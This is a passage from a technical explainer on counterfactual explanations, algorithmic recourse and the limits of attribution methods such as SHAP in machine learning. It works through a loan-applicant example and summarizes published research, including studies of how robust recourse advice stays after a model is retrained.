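The first term penalizes counterfactuals that don't reach the desired decision. Unlike Wachter's squared difference, it stops penalizing a counterfactual once its score is safely past the threshold. The second term is the average distance from the applicant. The last term is the determinant of a matrix K, whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1 / (1 + the distance between them).

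For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of the matrix's off-diagonal entry. The savings change and the income change are 3.5 + 4.2 = 7.7 apart, so the entry is about 0.11 and the determinant is 0.99. Savings of 12.5 and savings of 12.8 are only 0.1 apart, which gives a determinant of 0.17. If the two counterfactuals were identical, the determinant would be zero.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on neural networks for four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and rearrest, with 500 cases from each. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when it generated ten per case. On the rearrest data, most of the ten from the next best method were duplicates or didn't change the prediction. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original cases, because varied options can't all be as close as possible.

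Later results vary more. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on two credit datasets, but that between 68 and 99 percent were valid on hospital triage data. The diversity term is still used, for example in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025).

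Varied options aren't necessarily sensible. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, one option DiCE generated for raising her predicted income was to become a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree.

### Changes that a person could make

The loan has the same problem. Wachter's distance doesn't work for the past default, because if a quarter of applicants have one, the median and the MAD are both zero. DiCE instead counts any change of category as 1. If the distances are added up, the nearest successful change is to remove the default and find a guarantor, at a distance of 2, but an applicant can't remove a past default.

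*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) reviews 39 papers with new methods and describes many of the methods as additions to Wachter's formula. Some vary only inputs that a person can change, and some penalize the number of inputs changed. Others penalize combinations unlike those in the training data. If hardly anyone earning 82 has savings of only 2, this penalty would steer the search towards a more common combination. The FACE method avoids unrealistic combinations by suggesting only real cases from the data, which it reaches through a chain of similar cases. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) proposes training the model itself so that its counterfactuals are plausible and actionable.

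Recourse is a change that the affected person could actually make to get a better decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, look for the action a that solves

minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with features x. It can rule out changes to age, allow a degree to be gained but not lost, and limit how far income can rise. The difficulty of a change depends on the percentiles it moves between, so raising income from the 50th to the 55th percentile can count as easier than raising it from the 90th to the 95th.

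Ustun and colleagues solve this with integer programming, which either finds the easiest action or proves that none exists. Suppose the applicant could raise income no higher than 60 and savings no higher than 7. The best possible score would be 30 + 14 − 15 = 29, so this applicant has no recourse. A search from random starting points could fail to find a solution, but it couldn't prove that none exists. The proof applies to linear models and to rules that can be written in linear form. For other models, they suggest a local linear approximation, which doesn't provide the same guarantee.

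Ustun and colleagues used the method to audit credit models. On data from 30,000 credit card customers, they varied a penalty that limits how many inputs a model uses. This barely affected accuracy, but with a heavy penalty some people had no recourse, and the median difficulty of recourse for the rest almost doubled. The cause was an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggest recording only recent defaults. If the lender did this, the refused applicant would eventually need only a guarantor to get the loan.

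Another audit compared a model trained on all borrowers with one trained without anyone under 35. To get approval, the median young adult needed to move at least one input by 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. Recourse therefore depends on choices that a developer may make for other reasons, such as which data to train on. A lender can check recourse before using a model.

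### When one change causes another

A counterfactual by definition changes some inputs and keeps the rest the same, but in real life the rest may change too. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a lender that approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so the formula gives $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

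Suppose, however, that people save 30 percent of their salary. The effect of a raise to $85,000 then takes three steps to work out:

1. Find what is particular to this person. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so they have $2,500 more than the rule predicts.
2. Set the salary to its new value of $85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, where the ordinary counterfactual asked for $25,000.

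The same applies to the refused applicant. If each extra thousand of income leads to an extra hundred of savings, that thousand adds 0.7 points to the score instead of 0.5. An income of 70,000 would then be enough, because savings would rise to 5,000. But side effects can work against the applicant. If they spend their 2,000 of savings on a training course and then earn 82,000, they will score 26, and the lender will refuse them again.

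Karimi and colleagues proved that making the changes in a nearest counterfactual generally produces exactly that counterfactual only if the changed inputs don't affect any others. They propose looking for the lowest-effort set of actions that changes the decision once all its effects on other inputs have occurred.

This requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which lenders rarely have. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that learning one from data usually requires assuming there are no hidden confounders, which can be unrealistic. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out because they considered accurate causal models too difficult to build and explain, and unnecessary for an applicant who only wants to check whether the lender's data about them are correct. That is reasonable for finding errors, but an applicant who is about to spend two years saving needs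 to know about side effects.

### Changing the decision without improving the person's prospects

A change can bring approval without making the applicant more likely to repay. The applicant could borrow 10,500 from a relative the day before applying and return it the day after. The lender would see savings of 12.5 and approve the loan, although the applicant's finances would be no better.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes what a decision depends on, even if that dependence doesn't reflect how the world works. They compare it to someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. It may be true that the Capricorn would be trusted less with a different star sign, but star signs have no bearing on who deserves trust.

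Published examples also include changes that may alter a model's output but not necessarily improve the outcome it predicts. Several of DiCE's suggestions for raising a person's predicted income include getting married, probably because married people in the data earned more, according to Mothilal and colleagues. Ustun and colleagues' lists of changes for loan applicants include getting a telephone together with asking for a smaller loan. A list for a 28-year-old includes going from no payments that were 60 to 89 days late to one such payment, which would not make someone a better borrower.

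Causal recourse solves only part of this problem. Karimi and colleagues model how an action affects the inputs, but not whether it makes repayment more likely. Ustun and colleagues suggest a partial check, in which lenders compare the effort needed for approval when people can change only inputs that affect creditworthiness, such as income, with the effort needed when they can also change easily manipulated inputs, such as social media presence. If approval takes much less effort in the second case, the model rewards manipulation.

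### How to measure a counterfactual

Anyone who can run the model can test a counterfactual by entering the hypothetical applicant and looking at the decision. An attribution has no equally simple test. Researchers commonly measure the following properties:

- Validity: the share of suggested changes that really produce the desired decision.
- Distance: how far the hypothetical case is from the real one.
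- Sparsity: how many inputs change.
- Plausibility: how close the hypothetical case is to real ones, for example its average distance from the nearest cases in the training data.
- Stability: whether nearly identical people get nearly identical suggestions.
- Survival: whether the suggestion still works after the developer retrains the model.

These are proxies for how hard the change would be to make, which is what an applicant cares about. None of the 39 papers that Verma and colleagues reviewed had tested this on users.

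A counterfactual can pass every test in the list and still leave a lot unexplained. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, argue that it doesn't explain how the model arrived at the original score or how the inputs interact. For example, an applicant advised to save 12.5 wouldn't learn that a guarantor doesn't help anyone with a past default.

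The CLEAR method combines counterfactuals with an equation that approximates the model locally. For each input, it finds the smallest change that alters the model's decision, then checks how well the equation predicts that change. In a diabetes example, the equation predicted that the decision would change once age fell to −0.74 on a standardized scale, but it actually changed at −0.92, an error of 0.18. Across five datasets, CLEAR's equations did better on this test than LIME's by over 40 percent on average. The comparison somewhat favors CLEAR, because it can use the true counterfactuals to fit its equations and LIME doesn't.

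### Does the advice survive a new model?

Saving 10,500 takes time, and the lender may retrain its model before the applicant returns. If the weight on savings falls from 2 to 1.9, an applicant who has saved exactly 12.5 will score 28.75 and be refused again. Savings of 14 would have been enough under both formulas. A recommended change therefore usually has to be larger than the minimum to still be enough after retraining.

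Several families of methods are meant to provide such a margin. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes some that guarantee an explanation stays valid for a specified range of model weights, and others that give a probability that it stays valid despite random differences between training runs. Developers have usually tested these methods against the kind of change each was designed to handle.

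Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested eight methods under the same conditions. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network. The alterations included slightly changing the weights at random, retraining from a different random starting point, retraining on a resampled dataset, and changing the network's size. They checked how many of the methods' valid counterfactuals still worked on the altered networks.

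Whether a counterfactual stayed valid after the model changed depended heavily on the kind of change. On breast cancer data, 96 percent of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method stayed valid after small changes to the weights, but only 50 percent did after retraining from a new starting point. For APΔS, a method designed for small changes to the weights, the figures were 94 and 11 percent. Small weight changes altered about 1 percent of the networks' predictions, while retraining on resampled data altered almost 5 percent. A guarantee against small weight changes is therefore of little use to an applicant whose lender retrains the model from scratch.

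The best method, RobX, had a survival rate of at least 99.4 percent on every dataset. It adds random noise to a candidate and checks whether the model's output stays high and steady. If it doesn't, RobX moves the candidate towards a real case that passes the check. However, RobX's stricter setting always produced the most distant counterfactuals. On a home-equity credit dataset, their average distance was 1.37, compared with 0.96 for the milder setting, with little or no gain in survival.

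A high survival rate can also hide failures, because it excludes counterfactuals that were invalid before the change. One method on wine data produced valid counterfactuals for only 73 percent of requests. Of those counterfactuals, 93 percent survived, so 68 percent of requests ended with advice that worked both before and after the change.

These networks had two small layers, so the percentages may not apply to a lender's model. But lenders can run the same kind of test by retraining their model several times with their usual process and checking their past advice against each version.

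### Instability and manipulation

Advice can also change when the model stays the same. If the spread of savings were 2.5, the savings change and the income change would both have a distance of 4.2, so a tiny shift in the data would determine which one the applicant received. Both changes would still be valid, and offering both would avoid the problem. Hidde Fokkema and colleagues have proved a more general conflict between recourse and robustness.

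Some instability comes from the search for a counterfactual. Wachter's method and DiCE improve a candidate step by step until no small step helps, so they may stop at a solution much worse than the best one. For two nearly identical applicants, the search can stop at different solutions, one requiring much larger changes than the other.

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how a dishonest lender could favor men and still pass a fairness audit. Suppose the auditor compares how much rejected men and women would have to change, on average, to get a loan. The lender trains a model for which the usual search finds equally large changes for both groups, but finds much smaller ones after a small, specific alteration to an applicant's starting data. The lender can then make that alteration only for men. In one example, changing a man's age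 by half a year was enough.

On data about loans and violent crime, the alteration made the change needed for a different result 2 to 20 times smaller for the favored group, with no loss of accuracy. The attack worked on four counterfactual methods, including Wachter's and DiCE. Adding noise to the starting point, searching fewer inputs and using a simpler model all made the explanations more robust, but Slack and colleagues don't present any of these as a complete defense. The attack depends on searches that stop before finding the smallest change, so an auditor with full access to a linear model could avoid it by using a method that is guaranteed to find that change, such as Ustun's.

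### Explanation cards

Even a valid, honestly reported counterfactual describes only one hypothetical applicant, whom real people seldom match exactly. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues consider a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

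By then, her age and income will also have changed, so her plan relies on assumptions that the bank's advice doesn't support. Günther and colleagues identify three that people are likely to make:

- Monotonicity: going further in the suggested direction still works, so a balance of $16,000 would also bring approval.
- Stability of the counterfactual: modest changes to other inputs, such as being two years older, do no harm.
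- Stability around the input: similar applicants would get approval by making the same change.

Advice based on a counterfactual can fail if a person goes further than it suggests. In one experiment, a random forest of 20 trees predicted whether people have a high income. One counterfactual involved longer working hours, but working even longer reversed the prediction again. The person receiving the advice has no way of knowing this.

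#### The formal conditions

Let x₀ be the applicant, x_C the counterfactual and t the approval threshold. The formal versions of the assumptions are:

- A region that contains x_C, and in which the model approves everyone, is monotonic in input j if f(x + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every x in the region and every λ ≥ 0. Here eⱼ stands for an increase of one unit in input j alone.
- x_C is stable if there are limits l < x_C < u such that f(x) ≥ t whenever l < x < u. In other words, x_C lies inside a box of cases that the model approves.
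- x_C is stable around the input if there are limits l < x₀ < u such that f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) whenever l < x < u. The model refuses everyone in this box but would approve all of them after the same change.

The loan formula is monotonic in income and savings, meaning that more of either never lowers the score. But savings of 12.5 are not a stable counterfactual. They give a score of exactly 30, the cutoff for approval, so any box around them includes someone with slightly less savings, whom the lender would refuse. Any nearest counterfactual that lies exactly on the boundary has this weakness.

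Savings of 13 give a score of 31, which is more than approval requires. The lender would approve anyone with an income above 39 and savings above 12.75, with or without a guarantor. The advice to save 11 more also works for similar applicants, including everyone with a past default, an income between 39 and 50, and savings between 1.75 and 5.

Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative about a model that could be any continuous function. Roughly, the counterfactual doesn't narrow down the model's outputs for other people, because a continuous function can pass through one known point and still take almost any value elsewhere. Monotonicity alone doesn't make it informative. Either kind of stability does, but the theorem also counts boxes too small to be useful, so an applicant needs to know the size of the box.

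#### A card for German credit data

An explanation card gives the applicant this information in ordinary language. Günther and colleagues' main example uses the South German Credit dataset, which has amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). The applicant has no savings, and the advice is to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. The card adds the following:

- The advice remains valid if savings go above 100 DM, but not necessarily if the applicant opens a checking account.
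- Housing and other credits make no difference.
- Changes in other inputs, such as the applicant's job or number of dependents, may alter the decision.
- The same advice applies to similar applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 DM in savings.

The warning about the checking account is the most useful part, because someone opening a savings account might easily open a checking account too. The advice on a second card, for predicted income, is for a person with a bachelor's degree to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The advice still holds if the person works more than 32 hours, but it may fail if they go on to get a doctorate.

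The software gets these limits from a decision tree. The answers along one path, such as savings below 100 DM, define a box of cases that all get the same decision. The box that contains the counterfactual, the approval box, is its region of stability. To find the similar applicants, the software takes the real applicant's box and keeps only the cases that the suggested change would move into the approval box. A neighboring box may also lead to approval, so the warning on the card is only that a new application outside the approval box may fail.

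In 2018, Ustun and colleagues warned that people could follow a list of changes and still fail by altering an input that the list didn't mention. They proposed also listing the inputs that must stay the same, or building in a margin. Explanation cards go further by giving the range over which the advice holds and the other people it applies to.

The cards are a good remedy for misleading advice, but so far only for simple models. Both examples use a single decision tree, whose boxes are easy to read. The lender's model adds up the outputs of 500 trees, so no single path gives the limits. Finding a large box in which every applicant gets approval would be much harder. A card also describes only the current model, so its limits may no longer hold after retraining. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people who read a card avoid the mistakes it is meant to prevent.

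## Can the answer to one question be worked out from another?

Anyone who has the loan formula can use it to answer the other three questions. Changing one input at a time shows that input's influence on the score. Running the formula on all 16 combinations of the applicant's and the baseline's inputs gives the Shapley values, and solving for a score of 30 shows which changes would get the loan approved. They still have to choose a baseline and decide what counts as a small change, because the formula defines neither.

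This gets much harder as models grow, even for someone with full access to them. If every path in the lender's 500 trees has five questions, each tree has 32 end points, and there are 32⁵⁰⁰ ways to pick one from each tree. Most of these combinations contradict themselves, but software guaranteed to find the smallest successful change has to rule them out. Some answers are also harder to compute than others. For a single decision tree with yes-or-no inputs, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that software can list, in polynomial time, every minimal set of inputs whose change would alter the decision. Polynomial time is usually manageable. The same is not true of listing the minimal sets of inputs that guarantee the decision, which cannot always be done in polynomial time.

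People who can't read a model often have only a post-hoc explanation, such as a list of SHAP values, that answers one of the four questions. They may try to work out the other three answers from it.

### From importance to a change in the decision

The refused applicant's Shapley values were −5 for income, −6 for savings, −19 for the default and −4 for the guarantor. The applicant needs 21 more points. It is natural to read each number as the points to be gained by replacing that input with the baseline's value, and to look for a pair that adds up to at least 21:

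| Inputs replaced | Score expected from the attributions | Actual score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default and savings | 9 + 19 + 6 = 34 | 30 | approval |
| Default and income | 9 + 19 + 5 = 33 | 29 | refusal |
| Default and guarantor | 9 + 19 + 4 = 32 | 32 | approval |

Removing the default and raising income to 50 would not be enough, although the attributions imply it would be. The guarantor also ranks last of the three by attribution, although it gives the highest score. This happens because the default and the guarantor interact, so the applicant can't gain 4 of the default's 19 points without a guarantor. The attributions also don't depend on the threshold. If the lender approved loans at 29, the change in the second row would succeed, but the four numbers would be the same.

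Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, make a general argument from such cases. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs whose replacement with default values changes the decision, where no smaller part of the set would do so. One of their invented systems has three inputs, all equal to 1 in the case they explain, and gives a positive decision if

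A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ ≥ 1

The score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. A₃ has the largest value, but it never affects the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is present, the score is already high enough, and if both are absent, A₃ adds nothing.

An obvious remedy is to attribute the decision instead of the score, by counting a positive decision as 1 and a negative one as 0. This correctly gives A₃ zero. But the same three attributions also fit two other systems that work differently:

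| Score | Attributions of the decision | Smallest sets whose removal changes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ | ½, ½, 0 | {A₁, A₂} |
| A₁A₂ | ½, ½, 0 | {A₁}, {A₂} |
| A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃ | ½, ½, 0 | {A₁}, {A₂}, {A₃} |

In the last system, removing A₃ alone reverses the decision, yet A₃'s attribution is zero. Removing it works against the decision in some orders and for it in others, and the Shapley value averages these effects to zero.

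Fernández-Loría and colleagues found similar problems with real data. They trained a model on 70 percent of 71,938 loans from Lending Club and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 23 percent. SHAP identified the same inputs as most important for two refused applicants. One applicant had six counterfactual explanations and the other had 15, but the only explanation they shared was that the loan was too large.

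They then allowed only the second applicant's loan amount and income to change. Each had an attribution of 0.5, and changing either one to the average would have got the loan approved. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to change both for approval, but both attributions stayed at 0.5.

This is convincing evidence that importance doesn't determine the counterfactual change, but their alternative also depends on a choice of default values. With averages as the defaults, loan size was a sufficient reason for refusing both of these applicants. When the researchers instead used values predicted from each applicant's other details, the loan amounts looked ordinary, and low income became the only explanation for both refusals.

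### From importance to influence

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods including SHAP and integrated gradients, a reader cannot in general infer from an attribution even whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. These methods are complete, which is another name for the efficiency property of Shapley values. They are also linear, which here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.

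Even in a model with one input, the attribution doesn't determine whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the score. Suppose the input is income, an income of 40 scores 20, and the baseline income of 50 scores 25. Attributions must add up to the difference between the two scores, so income gets 20 − 25 = −5. The score could rise steadily between the two incomes, or it could fall to 19 at an income of 42 and then climb to 25. The attribution is −5 either way, but a small increase in income helps the applicant in the first model and hurts in the second. By linearity, the same problem arises in models with more inputs, since the income function could be one term in a longer sum.

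The theorem concerns any rule that looks only at the attribution and decides which of two behaviors the model has near the case, such as rising or falling. The rule's sensitivity is its worst-case probability of recognizing one behavior, and its specificity is its worst-case probability of recognizing the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee a better combination than guessing does. The proof assumes the following:

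- The attribution method is complete and linear.
- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the baseline population lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include any behavior under consideration near the case, combined with simple functions made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

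The loan formula doesn't meet the last condition. Someone who knows that income has a constant weight can divide income's attribution of −5 by the income gap of −10 to get the correct slope of 0.5.

Because the theorem is about the worst case, it doesn't show how often people would be wrong about real models. Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a simple family of one-input models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For the case and baselines they considered, the sign of the attribution differed from the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

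They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For individual inputs, they tested whether attributions could be used to predict which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. The changes were up to a tenth of the input's range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

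The test of direction was too harsh, because it treated a high attribution as evidence that raising the input raises the output. In a linear model, a SHAP value is the input's weight multiplied by its difference from the average, so an input that raises the output gets a negative value for everyone below average. For example, the refused applicant's income has an attribution of −5, although more income would help. Reading SHAP values this way would fail about half the time even on a linear model. This may also be why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each input's minimum, since no value can then be below the baseline. The sensitivity test avoids this problem because it used only the size of the attributions, so its mostly poor results are stronger evidence against the methods.

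Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. They assume that the output can't change by more than the input does, and look for a change of at least 0.01 in the output when the input changes by up to 0.05. By their formula, five randomly chosen runs have an over 90 percent chance of detecting a sensitive input. Ten inputs that may change together require about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This makes the method practical for a question about one input but not for a general search.

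### Attributions as directions for recourse

An applicant could also treat an attribution as a direction to move in, raising the inputs with positive numbers and lowering those with negative ones. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) calls a method recourse sensitive if this direction always leads to a good enough result within the distance the person can manage, provided such a result exists. A counterfactual counts as an attribution too, because subtracting the real applicant's input values from the hypothetical applicant's gives a number for each input.

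"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust" also requires the method to be robust, or stable, which formally means that the attribution must be a continuous function of the inputs. It proves that for some models, no method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

An invented lender shows why. It makes small loans of up to 10,000 and large ones of at least 20,000, and refuses requests in between. In thousands, its score is (amount − 15)², and it approves at 25. Suppose applicants can change the amount by at most 6,000:

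- Someone asking for 13,000 has to ask for less, because 20,000 is out of reach. The attribution must be negative.
- Someone asking for 17,000 has to ask for more, so the attribution must be positive.
- Between 14,000 and 16,000, either direction works.

An attribution that never jumps must equal zero somewhere between 14,000 and 16,000. An applicant at that point gets no direction, although two are available. For example, SmoothGrad's attribution never jumps, and it is exactly zero for an applicant who asks for 15,000.

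The theorem assumes that whether a result is good enough depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. For some pair of outputs, moving from one to the other must be good enough while staying put isn't. The possible inputs must also include a straight line longer than the distance a person can manage, and the person must be free to move anywhere along it. Under these conditions, at least one continuous model has the conflict, but many models don't.

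Fokkema and colleagues show that the conflict cannot arise when people want approval, can change their inputs freely, and the approved cases form a convex region. A region is convex if any applicant whose inputs lie on the straight line between those of two approved applicants is also approved. The nearest counterfactual, measured by ordinary straight-line distance, is then both recourse sensitive and robust. The loan formula meets this condition for applicants with a past default who can change only income and savings, because it approves them whenever 0.5 × income + 2 × savings is at least 45.

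Few complex models meet such conditions. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over robustness when the two conflict, which seems right for someone who has been refused a loan. They also suggest giving several directions instead of one. The applicant asking for 15,000 could then learn that both 10,000 and 20,000 would be approved, and the list would not have to change abruptly for people asking for slightly more or less.

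### An exact link between "why" and "why not"

Logic-based research has found two kinds of explanation that do determine each other. To apply it to the refused applicant, let each of the four inputs take either the applicant's value or the baseline's. There are then two ways to explain the refusal:

| Smallest sets of changes that bring approval | Smallest sets that guarantee refusal when held fixed |
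|---|---|
| Default and guarantor (score of 32) | Default (score of at most 20) |
| Default and savings (score of 30) | Guarantor and savings (score of at most 29) |

The sets on the left answer "why not approval?" and those on the right answer "why refusal?". To guarantee refusal, a set has to block every route to approval, so it must include at least one input from each set on the left. The default is in both sets on the left, so holding it fixed is enough to guarantee refusal. If the default isn't held fixed, the guarantor and savings must both be, because each blocks a different route. Likewise, a change that leads to approval has to break every guarantee of refusal, so it must include at least one input from each set on the right.

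Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that the sets of inputs that guarantee a result can always be worked out from the sets that allow it to change, and vice versa. They call the first kind abductive explanations and the second kind contrastive explanations. The explanations of each kind are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one member with every explanation of the other kind.

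The theorem assumes the model can be written in formal logic, and a "guarantee" must hold for every permitted value of the other inputs. It builds on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. According to *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023), the theorem is instrumental in listing all explanations of either kind. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) extends the logical approach to questions of the form "why P but not Q?" by computing causes for both outcomes and comparing them.

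A complete list of one kind is therefore enough to work out the other, but neither list shows how large a change has to be. The lists also depend on which values are permitted. Income appears in neither column of the table, because raising it from 40 to 50 never makes the difference between refusal and approval. If income and savings could take any value, income would appear in both columns. The smallest successful changes would be {income}, {savings} and {default, guarantor}, and the sets that guarantee refusal would be {income, savings, default} and {income, savings, guarantor}.

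### Do Shapley values give credit to irrelevant inputs?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, and irrelevant otherwise. An input is in one of these sets exactly when it is in a minimal set of inputs that can be changed to alter the decision, so either kind of set can be used to identify the relevant inputs. They argue that Shapley values are misleading because they can be nonzero for irrelevant inputs and zero for relevant ones.

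The loan seems to support them. With two values for each input, income is irrelevant to the refusal, but its attribution of −5 is larger than the guarantor's −4, and the guarantor is relevant. However, those numbers divide up the score, whereas relevance concerns the decision. To attribute the refusal itself, go through the same orders of switching from the baseline to the refused applicant, and credit the input that turns approval into refusal:

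- The default gets the credit unless the guarantor and savings have both switched already. That happens in a third of all orders, so the default gets 2/3.
- In the remaining third, the credit goes to the guarantor or savings, whichever switches later. Each gets 1/6.
- Income never turns approval into refusal, so it gets 0.

These attributions agree with the logical account because switching an input to the refused applicant's value never turns a refusal back into an approval. Whenever that is true and there is a single baseline, an input gets zero attribution exactly when it is irrelevant, and the attributions can be calculated from the list of sets that guarantee refusal. The sets can't be worked out from the attributions, because Fernández-Loría and colleagues' first two systems have the same attributions but different sets.

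Attributing the decision doesn't always solve the problem. In the third of those systems, A₃ is relevant because removing it reverses the decision, but its attribution is zero. Huang and Marques-Silva's example shows the opposite error, in which an irrelevant input gets a nonzero attribution. In a lending version of their example, a lender approves homeowners who have paid off their mortgage and tenants who have a guarantor. It refuses a homeowner who has a mortgage and a guarantor. Owning the home and having a mortgage are enough to ensure the refusal, so the guarantor is irrelevant, but it still gets a nonzero attribution.

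Huang and Marques-Silva fill in missing inputs with every combination of values, all equally likely. Half of all combinations get approval, so the gap to divide among the inputs is −1/2. Their formulas assign −1/4 to owning a home, −3/8 to the mortgage and +1/8 to the guarantor. The guarantor receives a positive share because having one would help if the applicant were a tenant, and the calculation includes tenants.

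*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the ranking can be wrong too. For any number of yes-or-no inputs, there are functions with a yes-or-no output for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one.

The criticism is correct for anyone who uses Shapley values to find out which inputs were enough to guarantee a decision. It is less persuasive as a general refutation, because an input that is irrelevant in this sense can still matter to the applicant. The homeowner has a guarantor, so becoming a tenant would be enough for approval. Without a guarantor, the applicant would also have to find one. Having a guarantor therefore affects which changes would be enough, even though it plays no part in guaranteeing the refusal.

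Huang and Marques-Silva propose a different measure, which gives zero to every irrelevant input and no others. Computing it requires listing all the minimal sets of inputs that guarantee the decision, which they acknowledge will be difficult for complex models. They also found that the SHAP software's estimates almost never ranked the inputs in the same order as the exact values.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

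Several researchers have tried to unite the questions using probabilities, which are less demanding than guarantees. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* presents LEWIS, a system named after the philosopher David Lewis. Its necessity score is the probability that an approved person would have been refused if an input's value had been worse. Its sufficiency score is the probability that a refused person would have been approved if an input's value had been better.

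In LEWIS's main example, a refused applicant named Maeve would have had a 28 percent chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture. Irrfan, who got a loan, would have had a 53 percent chance of refusal with a worse credit history. LEWIS ranks the reasons for a refusal by sufficiency and the reasons for an approval by necessity. For recourse, it looks for the smallest set of actions with a high sufficiency score, so it uses the same kind of probability to measure importance and to find what would change the result.

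The scores are less useful when everything about a person is known. If the refused applicant's default disappeared and nothing else changed, the applicant would score 24, so the default's sufficiency is zero, even though it has the largest Shapley value. Scores between 0 and 1 come from averaging over people who differ in other ways, or from uncertainty about side effects.

LEWIS also needs a causal diagram showing which inputs affect which others, but it doesn't need the exact equations. An example from Gao and Zhao shows that records alone can't replace this diagram. A model has two statistically independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and it outputs the second. The first input appears to have no importance, but reversing it would reverse the output if the second input is the first multiplied by a hidden random sign. The model and the records would be the same whether or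 not the second input was produced this way.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) regard necessity and sufficiency as the basis of all successful explanations. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, they present an algorithm for finding the factors that explain an output in a given context, and use the two concepts to unify apparently different methods.

*Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021), a doctoral thesis, combines attributions and counterfactuals by adapting Shapley values to a person's preferences and beliefs. In one example, Bert and Ernie have identical medical data, but Bert wants to reduce his risk of diabetes without eating fewer carbohydrates, and Ernie wants to reduce his without eating less fat. The method compares each of them with a different set of cases, so they get different attributions.

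Choosing a comparison that suits the person makes an attribution more relevant but doesn't turn it into a counterfactual. The refused applicant's baseline is someone who got the loan, which is presumably the comparison the applicant cares about, but the attributions still led to the wrong answer about the effect of replacing the default and income.

### What an explanation reveals about the rest of the model

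People often use an explanation of one case to draw conclusions about others, such as themselves in two years' time. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine when this is justified. Their definition works by elimination:

1. The recipient knows that the model belongs to some class, for example that it is a decision tree.
2. The output for the recipient's own case rules out every model in the class that would give a different output.
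3. The explanation rules out every remaining model for which it would be wrong.
4. The explanation is informative if it narrows down the predictions for other cases. If someone draws a large enough random sample of cases, there must be some chance that the models left after step 3 can't produce every pattern of outputs that was possible after step 2.

The proofs cover four kinds of explanation, on the assumption that the data can fall anywhere in the space of inputs. One of these, the anchor, is a rule such as "income below 45 and a past default", together with the share of matching cases that get the same decision.

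| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be any | Becomes informative with |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable function, even with a known limit on its slopes | a limit on the slopes and on how fast they change |
| SHAP with independent draws | decision tree, or additive model whose curves are trees | a limit on the depth of a decision tree |
| Anchor with exceptions | decision tree | a limit on the tree's depth, or a rule without exceptions |
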